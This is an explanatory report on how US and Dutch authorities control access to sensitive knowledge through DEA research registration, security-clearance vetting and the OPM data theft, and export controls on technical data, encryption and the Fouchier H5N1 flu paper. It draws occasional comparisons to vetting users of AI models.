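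The DEA defends its strict rules as a way to prevent diversion, the movement of drugs from legal hands into the illegal market. Laboratory stocks are pure and can be extremely potent. One gram of LSD contains about 10,000 doses of 100 micrograms, so a dishonest scientist could carry thousands of doses home in a pocket. Someone who knows how to make a drug could also make more than the protocol needs. These risks are good reasons for locked storage and limits on quantity, but weaker reasons for the DEA to review the scientific plan, which the FDA or a funder has often examined already.

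Most research on drug scheduling concerns people other than registered scientists. Medical Xpress (2021) describes a review of 90 articles that compared outcomes before and after scheduling changes. More than half dealt with substitution, in which people turn to a different drug, and most of those concerned the 2014 US decision to tighten controls on hydrocodone, a prescription painkiller. Studies of controls on precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, focus on manufacturers and supply. None of this work shows how often registered scientists divert drugs.

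Public evidence of diversion by researchers is scarce. The DEA website lists more than 40 formal decisions about individual practitioners and businesses between June and early November 2026, one of which the agency later rescinded. Almost all concern doctors, dentists, nurses, clinics and pharmacies. One concerns a company with "research" in its name, but the decision's title does not show what the case was about.

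This is only a rough check. The DEA said in 2019 that it had registered a little over 500 people to study cannabis, compared with roughly two million registrants of all kinds, so even a fairly high rate of theft by researchers would produce few cases. A low rate also would not prove that protocol reviews work, since the safes and inventories might be preventing theft instead.

A more useful test would compare losses at Schedule I laboratories with losses at those that hold fentanyl or cocaine under Schedule II. If the Schedule II laboratories lose no more of their stock, the additional review for Schedule I probably prevents very little. The DEA could start with the theft and loss reports that registrants already have to file.

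### The 2025 notice procedure

Congress tried to shorten the process in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (HALT Fentanyl Act, 2025). Its main purpose was to put chemical relatives of fentanyl permanently in Schedule I, but one section changed the research rules for every Schedule I drug.

A project qualifies for a faster procedure if the FDA has cleared the drug for trials, or if the health, defence or veterans' department conducts or funds the research. The scientist sends the DEA a notice that names the drug and the quantity, identifies the grant or FDA application, and shows that state law allows the work. If she already holds a registration for Schedule I or II research, she may begin 30 days after sending the notice, without waiting for approval. If she does not, the DEA has 45 days to register her or begin formal proceedings to refuse registration.

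Under this procedure, the FDA or the funder reviews the science, while the DEA still controls quantity by limiting a scientist to the amount she has declared. She can send another notice if she needs more. A privately funded laboratory study with no FDA application does not qualify, which excludes some early work that might later lead to a trial.

The Act also lets colleagues at the same institution work under one scientist's registration if she names them and accepts that the DEA can count their conduct against her when it considers revoking the registration. The DEA has 30 days to object. One registration can cover several sites if a single institution controls them and they are in the same city or county. Adding another drug from the same schedule no longer requires a new inspection, although the DEA may still conduct one.

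Another provision addresses the problem that ended Nutt's project. If the government adds a drug to Schedule I during a study, a scientist who already has a Schedule I registration may continue, as long as she applies within 90 days to have it cover the new drug. A scientist without a registration must get one before continuing. In October 2026, two early-career scientists and a drug company asked for a hearing on a DEA plan to put five psychedelic compounds in Schedule I. *Scientists Launch Legal Challenge to DEA's Proposed Psychedelic Scheduling* (2026), a press release for their side, says that one of the scientists has spent about six years studying how such compounds act in the body.

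### A missed deadline

These provisions took effect when President Trump signed the Act on 16 July 2025. Congress gave the Attorney General six months to issue the detailed rules and allowed the rules to take effect immediately, before public comment. The deadline of 16 January 2026 passed without any rules. In February, the non-profit BrainFutures warned in its guide for researchers, *The HALT Fentanyl Act* (2026), that the DEA had not explained how or where to send the notices.

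One scientist with a Schedule II registration had already written to the Attorney General under the new procedure and, as a precaution, filed an ordinary application at the same time. The scientist said that the letter went unanswered and that local DEA officers "appeared largely unfamiliar with the specifics of the legislation", according to *U.S. Attorney General Misses Legal Deadline to Issue HALT Fentanyl Research Guidelines* (2026). This is a single anonymous account, published by Students for Sensible Drug Policy (SSDP), which campaigns against the war on drugs.

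However, no one disputes that the rules are missing. Senators Martin Heinrich (a Democrat), Bill Cassidy (a Republican) and Angus King (an independent) wrote to Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, to complain about their absence. In the letter, which Heinrich's office published, they asked when the department will comply, whether researchers can submit notices electronically, and whether DEA staff have had any training on the Act. They wanted answers by 31 July 2026.

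SSDP reported on 16 July that there were still no rules, and that several people at a psychedelic research conference in February had never heard of the Act. No rule on the DEA list from then until early November mentions the research provisions in its title. The agency has used at least one of those provisions. *DEA Bans Bizarre Chemical* reports that when the DEA added the synthetic cannabinoid CUMYL-PEGACLONE to Schedule I in May, it gave existing Schedule I researchers the 90 days to apply. The DEA could easily include that provision in a scheduling order it was already writing, whereas the notice procedure requires it to set up something new.

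### Lopsided blame

As with pathogens, it is hard to see what research the rules prevent. If a registered chemist sells LSD from the laboratory safe, the DEA gets the blame. But if the requirements lead a psychiatrist to study an ordinary antidepressant instead, no patient knows to complain about the treatment that the original research might have led to. Officials therefore have little reason to approve applications quickly when asking for another document risks only annoying the applicant.

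This imbalance can keep a strict rule in place even if every official involved values research. The DEA registers scientists through its Diversion Control Division, which the public expects to prevent diversion. A company that vets biologists before they use an AI model has a similar problem.

Blame is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the DEA has also missed deadlines when many more people were waiting. In 2008 Congress told it to create a special registration for doctors who prescribe controlled drugs by telemedicine without first seeing the patient in person. A later law set a deadline of October 2019 (Mondaq, *DEA Appears Close To Finalizing Telemedicine Special Registration*, 2026). The agency signed the final rule on 30 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *DEA Finalizes Special Registration For Telemedicine*, 2026).

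But the DEA gave those patients temporary relief while they waited. It relaxed the requirement for a visit in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and extended that relief four times. Ending it would have cut people off from medicines they were already taking, and they would have noticed immediately. Scientists waiting for the HALT rules have had no comparable relief, so most still depend on the old procedure.

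Medical cannabis businesses also got faster service. After the April 2026 order, the DEA opened a 60-day application window, with instructions to try to process those applications within six months. High Times' *DEA Opens New Schedule III Registration Portal for Medical Cannabis Businesses* reports that on 5 October the agency opened another registration process for manufacturers, distributors and testing laboratories. These businesses had a presidential order behind them, large tax savings at stake, and money and lawyers, so they would have complained about any delay.

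The 30-day notice lets a qualified scientist start work if the DEA does nothing. This was sensible because an agency is blamed more for approving research that causes harm than for delaying useful research. The weakness is that scientists still needed the DEA to tell them where to send the notice.

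## Security clearances and the 2015 theft of vetting files

A security clearance is the US government's decision that a person may see classified information. The government vets far more people for clearances than for work with pathogens or Schedule I drugs. In October 2022, about 5.4 million people were eligible to see classified information or hold a sensitive post, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office.

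The three levels of clearance, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, reflect how much damage a disclosure could do. A clearance holder may open a particular file only if she needs it for her work.

### From form to decision

To apply for a clearance, a person needs an agency or contractor to sponsor her for a job that requires one. She then gives her fingerprints and fills in a form of more than 100 pages about where she has lived and worked, her relatives, foreign contacts, debts, arrests, drug use and some kinds of mental health treatment. Mistakes at this stage cause delays. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, shows that investigators rejected 2.9% of submissions between April and June 2026 and that each rejection took an average of 12.5 days to resolve.

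The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out 95% of the government's background investigations. For a Secret clearance it mostly checks records, and for Top Secret its investigators also interview the applicant and people who know her. The agency did 426,400 Secret and 142,800 Top Secret investigations in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its acting director's *Statement by Deputy Under Secretary of War for Intelligence and Security* (Overbaugh, 2026).

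Officials then decide whether to grant the clearance, a step called adjudication. The FBI check for pathogen work looks for people in barred categories, but adjudicators have to weigh the whole record against published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money and alcohol. A large debt may count against an applicant, though a repayment plan may help her case. If the adjudicators refuse her, she can usually respond to their reasons and appeal.

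About 80% of the people the government vets, including those who need no clearance, start work before their vetting is complete, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). They start after a preliminary decision based on their forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks. The figure is approximate because only about half of agencies supplied data for the latest quarter.

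The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five to ten years. It now enrols them in continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert officials to anything new. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

### The backlog

The number of unfinished investigations has swung widely over the past decade.

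| Date | Pending investigations |
|---|---:|
| August 2014 | about 190,000 |
| April 2018 | 725,000 |
| Some time after October 2019 | 188,000 |
| September 2024 | just over 290,000 |
| January 2026 | about 100,000 |
| April to June 2026 | over 152,000 |

The backlog fell after 2018, rose again by 2024, and then fell by January 2026. Overbaugh gave Congress figures for only those three dates, which suggest a steady improvement because they omit an earlier low of 188,000, reported in DCSA's *FY20 NDAA HR2500 House Report Response* several years before 2024. The 2018 and 2026 totals are also not directly comparable, because since early 2022 the total has covered only initial investigations. Miller (2018) estimated in *2018 State of the Security Clearance Process* that 28% of the cases then pending were reinvestigations. Without those, the 2018 peak would have been roughly 520,000, so the fall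 since then is still large.

Officials credit several changes for the first decline. The backlog began to shrink in mid-2018 after new policy guidance, according to FAS's *Backlog of Security Clearance Investigations Declines*. Charles Phalen, who ran the investigations bureau at the time, also pointed to automation, video interviews and 2,000 more investigators, Executive Gov reported. DCSA also put off reinvestigations and enrolled people in automated checks instead, according to its *Deferment FAQ*. Deferring reinvestigations reduced the backlog partly by removing work from it. That was reasonable if the automated checks were an adequate substitute, but it did not make investigators any faster.

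The causes of the second decline are less clear. Overbaugh credited "targeted solutions" without saying how much each contributed, and the council credited efforts to reduce waste. The federal workforce also shrank in 2025, which may have reduced demand. The backlog has since grown again, partly because continuous vetting produced more alerts that needed an investigator. The council's two reports for the same quarter give different figures for its size, 152,000 cases and 121,000.

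Shrinking the queue also did not shorten waits, at least at first. Czyz (2026) testified for the GAO in *Personnel Vetting* that initial Top Secret clearances took increasingly long between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years. By early 2025, the fastest 90% of cases took an average of 206 days, against a goal of 114.

There are two likely reasons for this. When an agency closes its oldest cases, they raise the average for that quarter. The backlog also counts only investigations, so a case that has left it may still be waiting for adjudication. ClearanceJobs reported that contractors' employees were waiting 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance in September 2026, including 126 days for adjudication. Across the government, the council's figure for the wait in high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, fell from 220 days in the summer of 2025 to 148 in early 2026.

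All these times may be inaccurate. GAO examined timeliness data from seven agencies and found 86% of it inaccurate, a third of it by 20% or more. Much of what the government told Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was.

Clearance delays harm workers and employers as well as the government. Representative Kweisi Mfume of Baltimore said at the House Oversight Committee hearing *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System* (2026) that about 9% of jobs in his region require a clearance. The council acknowledges that many qualified people have given up on government work because of the vetting, but it does not estimate how many.

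### The stolen files

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most background investigations, announced that intruders had copied records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million had applied for a background investigation, and most of the rest were applicants' spouses or partners. OPM first thought the intruders had taken 1.1 million sets of fingerprints, but later raised the figure to 5.6 million. In a related theft, intruders took the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. Many people were in both groups, so Czyz puts the combined total at just over 22 million.

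These files are unusually valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The form asks applicants about debts, affairs, relatives abroad and anything else that might make them vulnerable to pressure, so that officials can judge the risk. Whoever steals the form learns the same things. The files could also help expose spies, because an American diplomat who has no file may work for the CIA, which keeps its own records. *The Washington Post* reported in 2015 that the CIA had pulled some officers out of the Beijing embassy as a precaution. Stolen fingerprints are a lasting problem for people who travel under false names, because they cannot change their fingerprints.

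US officials blamed hackers working for China, and the Chinese government denied responsibility. Little is publicly known about what the thieves have done with the files.

The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee concluded in 2016 that OPM could have prevented the theft. OPM's inspector general had warned about weak security since at least 2005, but the agency still had not put basic protections in place. In 2014 its staff detected one intruder, watched the intrusion for two months and shut it down. They missed a second intruder, who later took the background files. The committee's Democrats thought the majority had paid too little attention to contractors' role.

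The theft harmed people the government had judged trustworthy, people it had turned down, and spouses who had never applied for a clearance. Any organization that vets people thoroughly collects their secrets and has to guard them for as long as it keeps them, and each extra question adds to what a thief could learn. An AI company that checked biologists' identities and research plans would have the same problem on a smaller scale. A similar theft there would give scientists another reason not to identify themselves.

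Vetting bodies can limit the damage from a theft by collecting less and deleting files sooner. But investigators want old files so they can compare a new application with what the same person said ten years earlier. The files stolen from OPM included records on people who had long since left government.

### The replacement computer system

In 2016 the President made the Defense Department responsible for the government's vetting computers. The department began to build the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), a single system to replace OPM's old ones, and expected to finish it in 2019. After several missed deadlines, DCSA paused the work in early 2024 and then decided to modernize the old systems instead of building an entirely new one.

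The cost is now $4.6 billion, of which the department had spent $2.4 billion by the end of the 2024 fiscal year and expects to spend the other $2.2 billion by 2031. According to Czyz, about $1.3 billion of the $2.4 billion kept the old systems running rather than paying for new software, and part of the $2.2 billion will pay for upkeep.

The department hopes to finish development by the end of the 2027 fiscal year. Czyz considers the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, because managers have not analysed which risks could cause delays. Until the new system is finished, DCSA depends on systems that it took over from OPM in 2020 and that still run on OPM's network. The GAO was still calling for better security for background investigation systems more than ten years after the theft.

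### What investigators and colleagues missed

Aaron Alexis had a Secret clearance when he killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013. He was working there for a defence contractor. The Navy had cleared him in 2008, when he was a reservist, and his next investigation was not due for ten years. He had not disclosed a 2004 arrest for shooting out the tyres of a car. The investigator found the arrest, but the report described Alexis as deflating the tyres and did not mention a gun.

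Later warnings did not reach the officials who could have withdrawn his clearance. Police arrested him in 2010 after he fired a gun in his flat. About six weeks before the killings, he told police in Rhode Island that he was hearing voices. His employer knew he was behaving strangely and briefly took him off the job, but did not tell the Navy.

US Investigations Services (USIS), then the government's largest investigation contractor, had investigated Alexis. In January 2014 the Justice Department accused USIS of reporting at least 665,000 investigations as complete without the required quality review, about 40% of the cases it submitted between 2008 and 2012. OPM paid USIS for finished cases, so USIS had a reason to finish them quickly. Its parent company settled in 2015 without admitting liability, giving up at least $30 million in payments that it claimed from the government.

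OPM said that Alexis's file had met its standards, which suggests that the standards themselves were inadequate. OPM ended its contracts with USIS in 2014, and the loss of so many investigators helped create the backlog that peaked in 2018.

Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, received a Top Secret clearance in 2021 and was soon sharing classified documents with an online chat group. His supervisors caught him looking at intelligence that had nothing to do with his job and told him to stop. An Air Force inspector general found in 2023 that some of them had deliberately withheld the full details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. A judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison in 2024.

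A more thorough first investigation, one that recorded the gun, might have stopped Alexis. Better initial vetting would have done less about his later illness or about what Teixeira did once he had access. As in the Ivins case, other people saw warning signs after the government had approved each man. These cases show how vetting can fail, but they are notorious failures among millions of clearance holders, so we can't use them to estimate how often it fails.

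### The arithmetic of rare events

Spies are hard to find, even in a well-run investigation, because there are so few of them. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for access and ten of them intend harm. Suppose also that officials use a check that catches 90% of those who intend harm and wrongly flags only 1% of the innocent, which is more accurate than most real checks could be.

The check will find nine of the ten. It will also flag 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Only one flagged person in roughly 1,100 is malign. In general, if *p* is the share of applicants who are malign, *s* the share of those whom the check catches, and *f* the share of innocent people whom it flags, then:

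share of flagged people who are malign = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, this is close to *ps*/*f*. Raising *s* from 90% to 100% would find the tenth person but would hardly change the odds that a flagged person is guilty. Cutting *f* to a tenth would make a flagged person about ten times as likely to be guilty. For half of the flags to be correct, the check could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 innocent people.

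If officials refuse everyone the check flags, they turn away about 10,000 innocent people to stop nine. If they instead spend a day investigating each case, the work would take one investigator more than 40 years, or a team of 100 about five months. A government might well think the investigations worthwhile.

A second check also helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates, it would leave about eight malign people and 100 innocent ones flagged. But if both checks rely on the same faulty credit report, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors.

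A National Research Council committee used a similar example in its 2003 review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, with ten spies among 10,000 employees. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 innocent employees. Examiners could reduce that number to 39, but then eight of the spies would pass. The committee concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees.

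If spies were only a hundredth as common as in the committee's example, there would be ten among a million applicants. The first polygraph setting would then catch eight of them and fail about 160,000 innocent people.

However, clearance investigators also look for serious debts, heavy drinking and undisclosed arrests. These are much more common than spying, so a larger share of those flags will be correct. The process may also deter some spies from applying. Nobody can work out the real odds for spies, because nobody knows how many have passed.

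### What continuous vetting changes

The main benefit of continuous vetting is speed. Under the old system, someone arrested a year after her investigation could keep her clearance for years before anyone looked again. According to an earlier edition of the Performance Accountability Council's progress report, DCSA estimates that officials now learn of problems three years earlier for people in high-risk positions and seven years earlier for those in moderate-risk ones. The estimate comes from the agency that runs the service, but it is easy to believe that continuous vetting finds problems sooner.

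The checks find problems that neither the employee nor anyone else has reported. Each quarter, they produce about 1.13 such alerts that call for action per 100 people enrolled. This figure does not measure betrayal, because an alert may concern something unrelated to espionage, such as an unpaid debt.

Czyz testified that the number of alerts needing human review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in the 2023 fiscal year to over 100,000 in the spring of 2025. The Department of Homeland Security, which uses its own count, handled more than 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). It rated 92% of them low-risk and 2%, or about 10,000, high-risk. These figures do not give a false alarm rate, because a low-risk alert may still be accurate.

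Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. If each quarterly search wrongly flags 1% of innocent people, and the mistakes are independent, about 18% of innocent people will have had at least one false alarm after five years. False alarms can do harm even if officials eventually dismiss them. According to Jamison, a contractor's security chief told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs.

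Continuous vetting can search only what somebody has recorded. It would probably have flagged Alexis's 2010 arrest. It would have flagged Teixeira's interest in intelligence unrelated to his job only if his supervisors had reported it, and some of them chose not to. Nor can it retrieve a document that an employee has already copied.

Officials also have to act on what they learn. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) describes an inspector general's finding that US Citizenship and Immigration Services left dozens of employees in their posts despite security concerns about them. The agency's parent department disputes the finding and denies that these employees held national security positions for years without proper vetting.

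## Export controls on software and technical data

Much of the information that could help a foreign army is unclassified and belongs to companies or universities, so security clearances don't control access to it. The US government restricts its spread through export law. Emailing a technical drawing abroad can require a licence, just as shipping a machine can. In June 2026 officials applied this law to two AI models.

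### What counts as an export

The State Department keeps the US Munitions List, which covers weapons, other military equipment and technical data, the information needed to design, make, operate or repair a listed item. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers a second list, which covers dual-use goods, software and technology. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, whether an exporter needs a licence for an item on this second list depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose.

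Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs but people can't easily read. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*, the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information.

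The rules would obstruct a great deal of ordinary science if they covered all research, so two exclusions exempt most of it. The first is for published information. The Commerce rules do not cover anything that its owner has put in a journal, a library or an open website without restriction, with a few exceptions, such as files that a machine can use directly to make a gun frame. They also do not cover a manuscript sent to a foreign editor if the author intends to publish it.

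The second exclusion is for fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and on which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. It goes back to a Cold War argument over Soviet interest in American universities. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that a significant amount of US technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that open university science had contributed little. President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), set the policy that the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that if national security required control, the government should classify the work.

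The directive made an exception for restrictions in US statutes, which include the export laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The Commerce rules have since adopted the exclusion, but a result comes under the rules if researchers decide to keep it as a trade secret or let a sponsor forbid its publication.

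### A professor, a design and a doctoral student

Suppose a professor of electrical engineering is helping a company improve an infrared camera. The company sends her its confidential design, which is on the Commerce list and needs a licence for export to Iran but not to Canada. She wants to give the project to a new doctoral student, who grew up in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen.

The exclusions don't cover the design, because the company has never published it. The professor intends to publish her own findings, but the controls still apply to confidential information that someone else gives her for the research. The student isn't exempt either. He is on a student visa, and the exemption covers only US citizens, green card holders and members of certain protected groups.

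The professor therefore has to work out which country she would be exporting to. The Commerce rules count only the student's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, so she would be exporting to Canada and needs no licence. If the camera were on the Munitions List, the State Department would count every citizenship the student had ever held. She would then need a licence covering Iran, which she would be very unlikely to get.

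Without a licence, she could not share the design with him, either in conversation or on paper. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory in California, counts reading plans, talking about them and some hands-on training as releases. He could still work on other parts of the project and help write up any results the team was free to publish.

This test is much cruder than a security clearance because nobody looks at the student's debts, record or reasons for wanting the work. Nationality is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of intent. The rule would stop some honest students because of their nationality, and it would not stop a dishonest student who has a green card.

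### A professor who ignored the rules

John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for breaking arms export rules. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Roth* (2011), a small company that Roth partly owned won an Air Force contract in 2004 to develop plasma actuators, devices for controlling the flight of military drones. Roth consulted on the project and signed a subcontract acknowledging that the second phase was subject to export controls.

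Roth proposed two of his research assistants for that phase, one American and one Chinese. The company objected to the Chinese student, Xin Dai, so they agreed that the American would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. The separation did not last, and Dai began to see the weekly reports. Roth then wanted to replace Dai with an Iranian student, who had already had access to the test equipment.

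The university's export control officer told Roth that the data was controlled and he could not take it abroad. In May 2006 Roth flew to China to give lectures, carrying a printed report, more reports on a flash drive, and a laptop that held another proposal with controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip, but Roth had Dai email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's address.

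A jury convicted Roth in 2008 on all 17 counts, 15 of them for illegal exports. He was sentenced to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. Roth argued on appeal that the early tests would have used civilian aircraft. The appeals court ruled that the controls covered every stage of a project whose goal was a military drone. It also held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2011, according to Export Law Blog's *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Roth Appeal* (2011).

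Courthouse News reported that this was the first conviction of its kind. Roth was entitled to the data himself, so the leak came from someone who already had authorized access. His colleagues and the university advised him correctly, but the system depended on him to follow their advice. One conviction is little evidence of how often professors break the rule, because a conversation in a laboratory leaves no customs record.

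### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Before 1996 the Munitions List included encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. An *n*-bit key has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key, and far longer than the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key.

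The best-known clash over these rules began in June 1991, when the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. In 1993 federal prosecutors in California began to investigate whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason. By then people all over the world were using PGP, and a conviction would not have reversed its spread.

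Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could take abroad. In 1997 Zimmermann's company published a newer version the same way, and volunteers in Europe turned the printed code back into a working program. Treating the book differently from a disk was absurd in practice, since both held the same text, but officials were reluctant to require export licenses for books. Today's Commerce Department rules still exempt printed encryption source code, while the electronic version can still be subject to control.

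American companies that wanted foreign customers had to sell them products with weaker encryption. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one of the 40-bit keys in eight days using spare time on his institute's computers. In 1996 Lotus instead gave foreign buyers of its Notes program 64-bit keys, but the National Security Agency (NSA) could read 24 of those bits and so had only 40 left to search.

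### What Bernstein and Junger settled

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal trial judge ruled the next year that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, two to one.

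That victory left no appeals court ruling that binds other courts, though they can still find Bernstein's arguments persuasive. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. A trial judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The government told him he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a licence to export some of the same material in electronic form. He sued, and lost in 1998. On appeal in April 2000, the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

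Junger's ruling is binding in the four states of the Sixth Circuit, but the judges did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. They accepted that a strong enough government interest might justify regulating code because it also makes computers do things, and they sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new rules. Neither case established that Americans have a right to export any software they like.

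### Foreign products and the retreat from control

By the late 1990s, foreign customers had many alternatives to American encryption. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a similar survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption methods, one of which, IDEA, was a Swiss design. The team judged foreign products about as good as American ones on average.

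Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the survey. The team also collected many of its entries from web pages and public appeals, and its list did not show sales or how well each program worked. The survey still showed that the United States was far from the only supplier, because even if half the strong products were useless, a foreign buyer would have had more than 80 to choose from.

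Some foreign companies benefited directly from the controls. Hoffman and colleagues quote a 1998 advisory report to the Commerce Department about Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers did. By then, Brokat had about half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so American companies had lost other business as well as encryption sales. Some of Brokat's success may have had nothing to do with encryption.

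The government loosened its export controls on encryption in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they submitted plans for key recovery, a system that lets investigators obtain the key to a message. In 1998, after the government had spent two years persuading companies to accept this arrangement, a small civil liberties non-profit, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, broke 56-bit encryption with a machine that cost less than $250,000 to build and found a key in 56 hours.

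Members of Congress also tried to relax the controls. One bill, the PROTECT Act of 1999, passed the Senate Commerce Committee but went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Instead, the administration relaxed the controls through rules issued on 14 January 2000, which let companies sell most strong encryption abroad after a technical review and required them to report some sales afterwards. The government could still review sales of strong products to foreign governments, military organizations and "nations of concern", according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*.

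George Washington University, which published the 1999 survey, later said in its *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* that the survey had "arguably" led to changes in the rules. The survey probably helped, but the lawsuits, the breaking of a 56-bit key and years of lobbying by software companies also added pressure for change, and nobody can separate their effects.

The weak encryption that the rules had produced remained in software after the rules were relaxed. In 2015 researchers found two flaws, called FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker force some web connections to use the old export-grade keys. More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable to FREAK when the researchers announced it that March. Logjam affected about 8% of the million most popular sites. Programmers had kept the export modes so that old software would still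 work, and then largely forgotten about them. Americans were also at risk, even though the original rules had allowed them to use strong encryption.

### The case that the controls bought time

Intelligence officials argued that delaying the spread of encryption abroad was valuable, because the NSA could read foreign targets' messages for as long as they used weak encryption or none. They never claimed that they could keep encryption out of foreign hands for ever. Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, told Congress in 1999 that immediately lifting controls on strong encryption would make the agency's work against foreign targets much harder.

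The best public evidence for a delay is a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarize. It found that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls might have discouraged companies from improving the security of general-purpose products. Weaker security would have hurt customers and helped eavesdroppers. Both agencies had an obvious interest in the controls, but they were admitting that the controls may have hurt American industry, which makes the finding more believable.

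A National Research Council committee gave the officials some independent support in the same year. The committee, most of whose members had received classified briefings, recommended gradually relaxing the controls without abolishing them. It also thought widespread use of encryption was inevitable and that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages.

None of this shows how much intelligence the controls produced. As late as 2015, fewer than half of the pages loaded in Firefox used encryption, although companies had been free to export it for 15 years. Much of the delay therefore came from cost, habit and lack of interest. The most important targets also had the most reason to seek better encryption than a 40-bit browser offered. In 2020 *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company whose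 rigged machines let them read many governments' messages for decades. Weak encryption abroad could clearly be very valuable, but in that case the agencies obtained it by selling machines rather than by refusing export licenses.

So the controls probably did yield some intelligence. The public record doesn't show how much, and the agencies that know have good reason to keep it secret.

### A licence to publish a flu paper

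In 2012 the Dutch government applied export controls to a scientific paper. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. He announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, then submitted the paper to the American journal *Science*.

A US advisory board on biosecurity recommended in December that Fouchier leave out details of the method. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) points out that the same board had quickly supported publishing work on the 1918 flu virus in 2005. The board changed its mind about Fouchier's paper the following March, after reading a revised version, although a third of its members still objected. The Dutch government then told him that he needed an export licence to send the paper outside the European Union.

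The officials relied on an EU regulation that covers dangerous pathogens and the technology for making them. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), many in the government had wanted to stop publication altogether, but export control was their only legal tool. Fouchier could have faced up to six years in prison or a €78,000 fine if he had published without a licence. He applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April 2012. *Science* published the paper in June.

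Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, took the government to court, arguing that the EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) explains why the judges rejected both arguments in September 2013. They found that Fouchier had gone beyond known methods by identifying the specific genetic changes that made the virus spread. They also said that the work was not basic research, because making the virus airborne was a practical goal, and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work qualified for the exemption.

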